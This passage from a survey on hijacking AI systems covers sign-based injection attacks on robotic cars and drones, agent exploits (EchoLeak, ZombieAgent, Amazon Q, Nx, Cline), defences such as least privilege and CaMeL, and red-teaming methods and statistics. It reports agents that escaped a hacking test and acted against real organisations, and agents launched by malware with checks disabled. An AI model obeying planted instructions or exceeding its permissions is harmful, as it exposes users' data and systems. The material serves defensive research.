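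These results support the first premise less than the perfect scores suggest. The self-driving model only had to produce a dangerous plan, so no car moved. The robot dog did carry out the actions, but the researchers gave it orders through its own phone app, which is close to misuse by an owner. An outsider would first need to reach the app or the robot's microphone. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, points out that automated attacks such as RoboPAIR need a lot of computing and considerable access to the target. The language models tested are also several generations old. Robey and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers before publishing them.

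Ordinary security flaws can give an outsider the missing access. UniPwn, another demonstrated attack, worked on robots from Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the Go2. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who disclosed it in 2025, reported that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect other robots nearby. The robots used a fixed encryption key, built into their software, to set up Bluetooth connections, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). Someone who extracts such a key from one robot can use it on others.

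Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) examined Unitree's G1 humanoid in *Cybersecurity AI* and found that it sent sensor and status data to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. This is a serious privacy problem but not a hijacking, because the robot was behaving as delivered. The researchers then ran an AI agent on the robot and showed that the agent could prepare attacks on other computers, including the manufacturer's cloud service. A hijacked robot can therefore threaten the network of the building it works in even if it never moves. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and promotes this type of AI agent as a defence, so independent replication would be useful.

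How easily an outsider can hack a robot depends heavily on the manufacturer. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes critical flaws in the G1 alongside sophisticated protections, such as two layers of encryption. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* notes that the industry widely regards Boston Dynamics' Spot as the standard for good security among robot dogs. It also reports that in October 2025 a Spanish computer security centre disclosed several significant vulnerabilities in a model that allied military forces use to guard perimeters.

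### Commands hidden in a robot's surroundings

An attacker may not need to touch the robot or its network. Many newer robots use vision-language models, which process images and text together and can read signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed a second vehicle in front of a small robotic car, so the correct command was to stop. They then added a printed sign with an instruction to go ahead.

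GPT-4o wrongly ordered the car forward about 4 per cent of the time when there was no sign. The figure rose to 88 per cent with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5 per cent with a sign beside that vehicle. For InternVL, an openly published model, the corresponding figures were 17, 54 and 42 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes identified the danger but still gave the wrong command. In one case, its explanation mentioned the risk of a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that the way was safe.

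The researchers also tested a simulated drone that had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. When they put a sign on the debris-covered roof marking it as safe, the drone went there in 92 per cent of runs.

Making an effective sign takes some work. Several plainly worded signs failed, and one of them succeeded only after the researchers changed its colours. For the drone, careful choice of colours and other visual features raised the attack's success rate with GPT-4o from 25.5 to 73 per cent. The threat model assumes that the attacker has no access to the vehicle but can query the same language model beforehand and knows the developer's standing instructions. An attacker who lacks this information would probably do worse.

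Other researchers have found the same weakness indoors. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) reports that commands written on walls and other surfaces can make a robot's model bypass its safety restrictions. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) covers notices, appliance labels and wall signs that a robot might read during a household task. In that experiment, the text went directly into the model's input rather than through a camera, so the measured success rates are an upper limit.

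*AuthGuard-R* (2026) reviews such work and adds that an attacker could also use speech, web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other agents. It also mentions attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped or distracted. This matters for robots whose inaction is dangerous, such as one carrying medicine to a patient. All these studies are demonstrations, and none shows that criminals have hijacked a robot with a sign.

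### Software agents

The evidence on software agents includes real crimes as well as demonstrations. The most thoroughly documented demonstration, EchoLeak, exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An attacker would send the employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot would retrieve the email along with the company's documents and follow the instructions. Its answer would then contain an image whose web address included the confidential information. The employee's program would load the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

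The employee did not have to click anything, and the attack got past three safeguards, including a classifier meant to detect prompt injection. Aim Security, which found the flaw, reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to steal data. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability record, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which also recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that the technical impact would be total.

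Fixing one attack route can leave another open. In September 2025, Zvika Babo of the security company Radware reported a similar flaw in ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, which could leak data from connected services such as Gmail and GitHub. OpenAI had restricted how ChatGPT handled web addresses after an earlier Radware discovery, but ZombieAgent got round that restriction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. This was also a demonstration, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December.

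In July 2025, an outsider carried out a real attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant. An access token in Amazon's build system had broader rights than it needed, and the outsider used it to add malicious code to the assistant's public source code. Amazon then included the malicious code in an official release. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the code contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources.

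Customers escaped damage because a syntax error kept the intruder's code from running, not because a safeguard worked. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) states that the code made no changes to any customer's systems. Amazon cancelled the token and issued a clean version. Johnivan's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (2025) reports that the intruder wanted to warn users about weak security, but whatever the motive, the intruder had no permission.

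The attack on Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, did far more damage. In August 2025, criminals stole a publishing token and released malicious versions of Nx packages. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, counts more than 1,700 users whose passwords, keys or other secrets became public. The attackers then used credentials stolen from at least 480 accounts to expose more than 6,700 private code repositories.

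The Nx malware also looked for AI agents on victims' computers. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks switched off and told it to search for sensitive files. About half of the victims had such an agent. Many searches failed because the agent was badly configured, was confined to one folder or refused the task. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Wiz found that agents extracted data in under a quarter of cases. The agents produced some 20,000 files in Wiz's sample, but these contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets.

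The attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000, so most of the harm came from conventional malware, which could already read the victim's files. The Nx case shows that criminals will try to use other people's agents, but it is weak evidence that hijacking agents made the criminals much more dangerous.

Prompt injection appears to have played a decisive part in a real attack in February 2026. The developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, had added an agent built on Claude to sort incoming bug reports. *Clinejection*, an account by the security researcher adnanthekhan, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could hijack this agent between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026. The agent's job shared stored files with another job that published new versions of Cline. An attacker could tamper with these files to steal the publishing credentials (Willison, 2026).

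Cline's developers didn't deal with the researcher's warning promptly. The AI Incident Database records that on 17 February an unknown person used a still-valid publishing token to release an unauthorised version. That version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking the user. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that the correction came about eight hours after the release. Users downloaded the unauthorised version roughly 4,000 times, according to a security blog quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

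Cline found no evidence of stolen user data and described OpenClaw as legitimate software. But OpenClaw had full access to the computers it was installed on. The harm was slight because of what the attacker chose to install, and the attacker could have installed something worse just as easily. Of these cases, Cline's fits the argument best, because an outsider used an agent's modest powers to gain access to thousands of machines.

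### Signs of criminal interest

Attackers are also leaving commands on ordinary web pages for any AI agent that reads them. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, and found both pranks and malicious commands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The scale of the threat is hard to judge from this figure because it is given without a starting number and counts attempts rather than victims.

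The security company Forcepoint examined ten cases in more detail. One contained complete instructions for an agent to pay 5,000 dollars to a PayPal account, and another contained instructions for coding agents to delete files (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*). Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. By August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Criminals therefore have a motive, but there is much better evidence of attempts than of successful theft.

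### What a takeover gives the attacker

The second premise is too simple, because a hijacker can get less than the system's full powers or considerably more. Miller and Valasek could disable the Jeep's brakes but could barely steer it. Someone holding a sign can influence one of a car's decisions but cannot take over the driving. The Cline agent sorted bug reports and had no authority to publish software, but its access led to credentials that could be used to publish it. To estimate the possible harm, a developer has to trace what each permission could lead to, including files and passwords that the agent shares with other programs.

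An attacker can also cause harm without taking over the agent's task. In July 2026, researchers in South Korea and the United States published an attack called agent data injection. *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a planted product review that makes a web agent press "Buy Now" when it is trying to press "Read More". The agent still tries to do what the user asked, but the attacker has falsified a fact it relies on, such as which button is which or who wrote a comment. Defences that look for hidden instructions work well against older attacks but mostly miss this one, because it contains none. Separate research teams published four attacks on agents, including this one, within ten days (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026).

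The evidence that hacked autonomous systems can do serious harm is so far stronger for software than for machines. The Nx criminals exposed thousands of private repositories, and a working version of the Amazon Q code could have destroyed customers' data. None of the robot or vehicle cases here injured anyone, but that is limited reassurance because researchers arranged all of them and few robots controlled by language models yet work among the public. A heavy vehicle plainly has enough power to kill, but it is uncertain how often an outsider could direct that power before something intervened.

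### Why the damage has to be limited

If developers could make prompt injection impossible, the first premise would often fail and the others would matter less. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, "may never be totally mitigated", because language models do not separate commands from data. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it.

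He suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its special rights for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in a conventional program. He thinks a language model will remain open to confusion, so developers should reduce both the chance of an attack and its effects. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

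The NCSC's warning draws on the history of SQL injection, which first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases that their developers had not protected. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

### Access rights, approval and physical limits

The most general way to limit damage is to give a system the minimum access it needs. David C recommends that when a language model processes information from someone, the model's rights should drop to those of that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could not then open confidential files, because the stranger is not allowed to open them. Under this rule, the Cline agent could have labelled bug reports submitted by the public but could not have accessed anything that the release job used.

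Minimal access can stop attacks that filtering lets through. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of malicious emails, an attacker who sends 1,000 will still get about 10 through. If the agent has no means of sending files outside the company, none of the 1,000 emails can make it do so. But the agent then can't send a file outside the company even when its user has a good reason to ask.

Officials are starting to apply this principle. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture said that agents should not inherit the access rights of the employees who use them, as MeriTalk (2026) reported. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security supplier, recommended splitting a job among several agents, each with only the rights it needs. He also wanted controls outside the model and a way for staff to shut an agent down.

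Human approval can protect against irreversible actions, such as paying a stranger, deleting a backup or publishing software, but only if the person sees what will happen. In the tests of agent data injection, the approval message for a click showed that the agent wanted to click on something, but not what or why. A coding assistant gave its reasons, but they were based on the attacker's false information. The approval system itself can also have gaps. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that some commands in two coding tools could run without confirmation if a user had opened a malicious file in a chat.

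People also get tired of approving an agent's actions. Rojas doubted that agencies had enough staff to involve a person at every step, while Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always take part. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or unusually costly, and to do the rest with restricted permissions.

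Robots need physical limits as well. A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so cutting a robot's speed to a third cuts the energy of a collision to a ninth. A 15-kilogram robot has 67.5 joules at 3 metres per second and 7.5 joules at 1 metre per second. Industrial robots that work beside people commonly have limits on speed and force for this reason.

A limit of this kind protects against hijacking only if the hijacker cannot switch it off. Robey and colleagues found that the Go2's language model could turn off the robot's own obstacle avoidance. A safer design would put such functions in a separate controller that accepts no commands from the model. *AuthGuard-R* similarly assumes that the robot's planner may be completely hostile. Even a perfect speed limit would not prevent all harm, since a slow robot can still block a fire exit. A driverless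 car also cannot stay slow on a motorway, where stopping suddenly may be as dangerous as carrying on.

When prevention fails, how far the harm spreads depends on how quickly people respond. David C advises developers to log what an agent does and to investigate failed attempts to use its tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries. After the Nx attack, GitHub removed the pages containing the stolen secrets, but more than 24 hours later almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. The figure fell to about 5 per cent after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. In the Jeep case, as well as issuing an update, Fiat Chrysler had the route through the mobile phone network blocked, so it did not have to wait for every owner to install the update.

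### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

A more ambitious approach is to design an agent so that nothing it reads can change what it does. The leading example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and co-workers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL changes the system around the language models without changing the models themselves.

Suppose that a user asks an agent to send a budget to the address given in the notes of a meeting. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so an instruction hidden in the notes can lead it astray. CaMeL works differently:

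1. One language model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address, open the budget, send it.
2. Another language model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it can't act on any instructions it finds.
3. An ordinary program, called an interpreter, carries out the steps. It attaches a label to every piece of data recording where it came from and who may see it.
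4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. If the address belongs to somebody who may not see the budget, it blocks the email or asks the user.

An attacker who edits the notes cannot add a step, because the program is already complete. He can still substitute his own address, so CaMeL needs the labels and rules. Conventional code applies these rules the same way every time, so the protection doesn't depend on a model's ability to recognise an attack.

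CaMeL's security makes an agent less useful. On AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI also used, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The defence therefore lost about one in twelve of the tasks an agent could otherwise do. An early version of the paper reported 67 per cent for CaMeL, so the loss has already shrunk. These were simulated office and banking tasks, and companies with messier work may lose more.

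CaMeL also depends on people to write good security rules. Strict rules produce many requests for approval, which users may learn to accept without reading, and loose rules let attacks through. The design doesn't suit some jobs at all, such as doing whatever a colleague's email asks, because the plan then has to depend on the email. CaMeL can't guarantee that a summary of a document written by an attacker is true, because a false statement can mislead the user without triggering any action.

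Robots are an even harder case because a driverless car cannot settle on a plan before it has seen the road, and must sometimes obey a sign held by a stranger, such as a worker directing traffic around roadworks. Burbano and colleagues considered making vehicles ignore written instructions or accept them only from verified people. They concluded that neither would work on a public street, and that a vehicle has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in its situation. This leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

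## Mock attacks on AI systems

A car that has to judge whether a roadside instruction makes sense will sometimes get it wrong, and so will an AI agent that reads its owner's email. Developers usually use mock attacks, or red-teaming, to find out how often this happens and how hard an attacker must work to cause it. The owner of a system authorises people or programs to try to break it, then repairs the weaknesses they find.

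In a mock attack, testers search for inputs that cause an AI system to make one particular error, so the result depends on their skill and persistence as well as on the system. An accuracy test, by contrast, counts the errors a system makes on typical inputs.

### How an exercise runs

The system's owner and the testers start by agreeing on a threat model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one from the late-2025 public competition that CAISI helped to analyse. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls only the text of one marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

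Contestants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know so much, so the organisers treat the contestants' success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this type. But each attack had only one turn to work, and a criminal who could see the assistant's response and then send a second email might do better.

The agreement also sets the scope of the test, which is the accounts, machines and data that the testers may touch. Testers often work on a copy of the system with simulated tools and invented data. They must also prevent the agents from acting outside the test. Agents escaped from a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

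The next step is to choose the targets and define the forbidden outcomes. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to an address outside the company, but "the agent misbehaves" is too vague to score. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. The harmful action always resembled the agent's assigned task. For example, an attack on a coding agent that was fixing a bug might aim to make it add a hidden security hole to the same program.

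The testers then attack the system manually, with software, or both ways. A person might notice that an agent is more likely to act on calendar entries than on emails and design an attack that exploits this, while a program can try thousands of wordings of an attack overnight.

How the organisers define success can greatly change the result. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer met other criteria, such as keeping the attack hidden from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts but met the other criteria in only about half of those, so its published success rate was 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5's published rate was 0.5 per cent, and the same arithmetic implies that it took the harmful action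 in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. A company that wants to know how often its agent will do damage, whether or not anyone notices, needs the higher figures.

The testers' report should let an engineer reproduce every attack. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that records the prompt, the model's response and a severity rating for each finding. The platform also matches findings to public catalogues of weaknesses, such as the top-ten list for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation. In a trial on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, the platform ran 674 attacks in 7,727 trials and recorded 573 findings. The stated success rate of 85 per cent matches the findings divided by the attacks. Dividing the findings by the trials would give about 7 per cent.

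The owner then fixes what the testers found by retraining the model on the attacks, adding a filter or removing a permission that the attack relied on. The system must then be tested again. Replaying the old attacks shows only whether the fix stops those attacks, so testers also need to devise new ones with the fix in mind. A single failed replay is also poor evidence that an update worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed even though nobody had tried to fix the models.

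Testers sometimes cannot check whether a developer's fixes work. In 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version, The Decoder reported.

### How an automated attacker works

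An automated attacker works in a loop. It proposes an attack, sends it to the target, receives a score for the response and uses the score to propose a better attack. RoboPAIR, the program that jailbroke robots, repeated this loop for up to ten rounds.

The score needs to measure more than whether the attack worked. If 50 attempts fail and the program records only that they failed, it can't detect whether it is getting closer. A judge model can rate how near the target came to complying. Some testers can also see the probabilities that the target gave to each word, which may show that a refusal was only slightly more likely than compliance.

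The attacker can use its earlier attempts and their scores as context when it writes the next attempt. This leaves its weights unchanged, and it starts afresh with the next target. Alternatively, developers can train the attacker on the scores, adjusting its weights to make the kinds of attack that scored well more likely.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI program that combined the two. The attacking model, also called GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5. In each round of training, the system picks a task, a target model and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises. Automatic checks then reject any final version that changes something a real outsider could not reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack is valid and succeeds.

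Wallace and colleagues used an untrained attacker to test whether revising attacks helps. They compared separate attempts with a sequence in which each attempt could build on the previous ones. For the same number of queries, the sequence broke more targets, particularly when there were many queries.

GPT-Red also learned to search methodically. In one exercise the target had to keep a four-digit PIN secret, and GPT-Red found it by repeatedly dividing the possibilities into groups and working out which group contained the PIN. If each step narrows the possibilities to a tenth, an attacker needs only four steps to find one PIN among 10,000.

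The targets trained at the same time, earning rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. GPT-Red's success rate against them rose when it discovered a new method and fell when they learned to resist it. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many targets with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks, and those that worked on one model often failed on others.

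Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-Red on a working system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, making the agent order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack used false information to suggest that a message came from a trusted administrator.

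### People and programs compared

GPT-Red can outperform people at a well-defined task. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the late-2025 competition, removed the attacks that people had written and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did best.

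This comparison has limits. OpenAI was testing its own program, GPT-Red, on its own model, and had trained GPT-Red against a range of its earlier models. The competition's designers had already decided where the attack would go and what it should achieve. Realising that a marketing email is a way into a company takes a different skill from writing the email. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

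Programs are usually cheaper per attempt than people, but a good one can be expensive to build. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of one of OpenAI's recent production models, which few other organisations could afford. Human contestants can also be cheap. The late-2025 competition offered 40,000 dollars in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than 5 dollars in prize money per success. That figure excludes the cost of running the event and the contestants' unpaid hours.

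Varied attacks are harder to generate. A program rewarded for success can keep earning rewards by repeating whatever works, but a developer learns little more from a thousand versions of one trick than from the first ten. *AutoPI* (2026) criticises most automated attackers for pursuing a high success rate at low cost. It proposes an attacker that uses a taxonomy to search for substantially different attacks. This attacker only needs to send inputs and observe the results, so outsiders can use it on closed commercial models.

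Claims that a program has invented a new method should be checked against what people have already done. Wallace and colleagues call one of GPT-Red's methods novel. In it, GPT-Red writes text that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's conclusion for its own. GPT-Red may well have found this independently, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had already recorded people using the same idea in a competition in March and April 2025.

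### Government tests and public competitions

The AgentDojo tests that CAISI published in January 2025 also showed how much a result can depend on the attacker's effort. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11 per cent of the time. Testers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on office tasks that the testers had not used for development.

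Both measurements used the same model. It resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had, so a developer who relied on those attacks would have reported good progress. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of an agent's environment. Repeating attacks had a separate effect, raising the success rate from 57 to 80 per cent over 25 attempts.

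Public competitions bring in far more attackers. The company Gray Swan ran the two large ones with detailed results available, with sponsorship from UK AISI and several AI developers.

| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
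| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

The two competitions used different models and scenarios, and the second usually required attackers to hide the attack from the user, so the similar rates in the last row don't show that security was unchanged between them.

In the first competition, every model broke the rules at least once in every type of scenario. Zou and colleagues found that indirect attacks, which reached the agent through material it read, succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks by the user. These figures are much higher than the rate per attempt, presumably because one session could include several attempts. The gap between indirect and direct attacks supports the view that agents are most vulnerable through the material they read.

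Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. One attack per scenario broke most models in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the share approached 100 per cent for most models. All of these attacks had already worked at least once, so the figures show what an attacker with a good collection can do, not how often a newcomer would succeed.

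Attack success rates in the second competition varied widely between models. The most robust were Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.5 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 per cent. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 4.8 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5 per cent. Contestants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

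Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were the most likely to work on others, with success rates of 44 to 81 per cent depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. One design, which presented the conversation as a simulation under the attacker's control, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A single contestant wrote all 63 versions of it. The results of a competition with hundreds of entrants may therefore depend heavily on whether a few very good ones take part.

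Gray Swan has since made the event regular, with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week competition on prompt injection against agents as companies deploy them, which it calls the largest and most realistic such challenge so far. Testing finished products is an advance on testing simulated ones, but the competition would need more than 1.8 million attempts to surpass the spring 2025 competition in size.

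*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a contest in March and April 2026 between 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, all built on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Before looking at the entrants' programs, the organisers ran a baseline test of their own attacker against their own defender, 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20 per cent of the time in nine. The model and the programs were the same throughout, so the differences came from the scenarios. An average over all 21 would be a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed in any one job that a company might give an agent.

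### Which systems have become harder to break

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. This tests resistance to a malicious user, so it bears only indirectly on hijacking by an outsider. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method of extracting help with biological weapons from the earlier one. Extracting such help from the later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

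Safeguards against biological misuse improved, but progress was much slower for other harmful requests, and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives an example in which jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who works at UK AISI, also reports that open models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply train away a model's refusals and switch off the filters around it, and the developer can't patch copies that other people have downloaded.

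More capable models are not reliably more secure. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from the spring 2025 competition. The scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. UK AISI attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into their defences.

Some newer models are clearly harder to hijack than their predecessors. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In OpenAI's tests on the same competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4 per cent for GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, the same program it used for the tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming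 Competition* describes DeepSeek's models, which were tested in a separate government evaluation, as more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American models.

An independent test in July 2026 found an even wider gap between developers. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts on four models. It then estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results:

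| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The low prices are stronger evidence than the high ones. FAR.AI broke Grok with 58 dollars' worth of effort, and some of the techniques came from public forums. The 14,000-dollar figure estimates the cost of finding an attack with this toolkit, but according to FAR.AI, a skilled person can find many more jailbreaks for some models.

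UK AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, relays this from OpenAI's own documentation. OpenAI says it reproduced the attacks and took measures against them. FAR.AI's clean result a few weeks later could mean that the measures worked, or that a toolkit of known techniques missed what experts would have found.

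### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Two short calculations show how little a test without successful attacks can prove. The first concerns repetition. Suppose that an attack has a 2 per cent chance of success each time, about the rate at which Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in the competition. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

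If each email independently has a 2 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 has an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. The chance passes 50 per cent at the 35th email and 95 per cent at the 149th, and sending that many costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent, as CAISI's repeated tests showed, and the competition results also suggest that successes cluster in certain scenarios. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success and each scenario received the same number of attempts, about 7 of the 37 scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Part of the difference may be because contestants chose where to spend their time. On the other hand, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

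The second calculation starts from a clean test. Suppose that testers choose 300 attacks at random from a large collection and all of them fail. The true success rate may still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, look for the value of p at which 300 failures in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

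If an attack fails in all of about 300 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is about 1 per cent. When no trial succeeds, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper bound on that chance down to 5 per cent, the testers would need about 5,800 trials without a success.

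Many tests are far smaller than 300 trials. In the baseline run of *Adaptive Adversaries*, three scenarios had no successes in 50 attempts each. The upper bound on the success rate for each scenario is about 5.8 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The other limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks like those in the collection. More trials can't remove this limitation, because nobody can sample at random from the attacks that people will invent next year. If CAISI's staff had drawn thousands more attacks from the older set, they would have measured the 11 per cent more precisely but learned nothing about the attack that worked 81 per cent of the time. Mock attacks are therefore much better at showing that a system is unsafe than at showing that it is safe, since a single successful attempt proves that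 a weakness exists.

A mock attack that finds no weakness is stronger evidence of security when the testers were skilled, knew the defence, had plenty of time and could change their methods. Seven hours of failed attempts by an expert are better evidence than a million failed replays of an old attack. The effort an attack takes is therefore often a more useful measure than the share of attempts that succeed, though it also depends on who is attacking.

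### Disputes over standards, independence and secrecy

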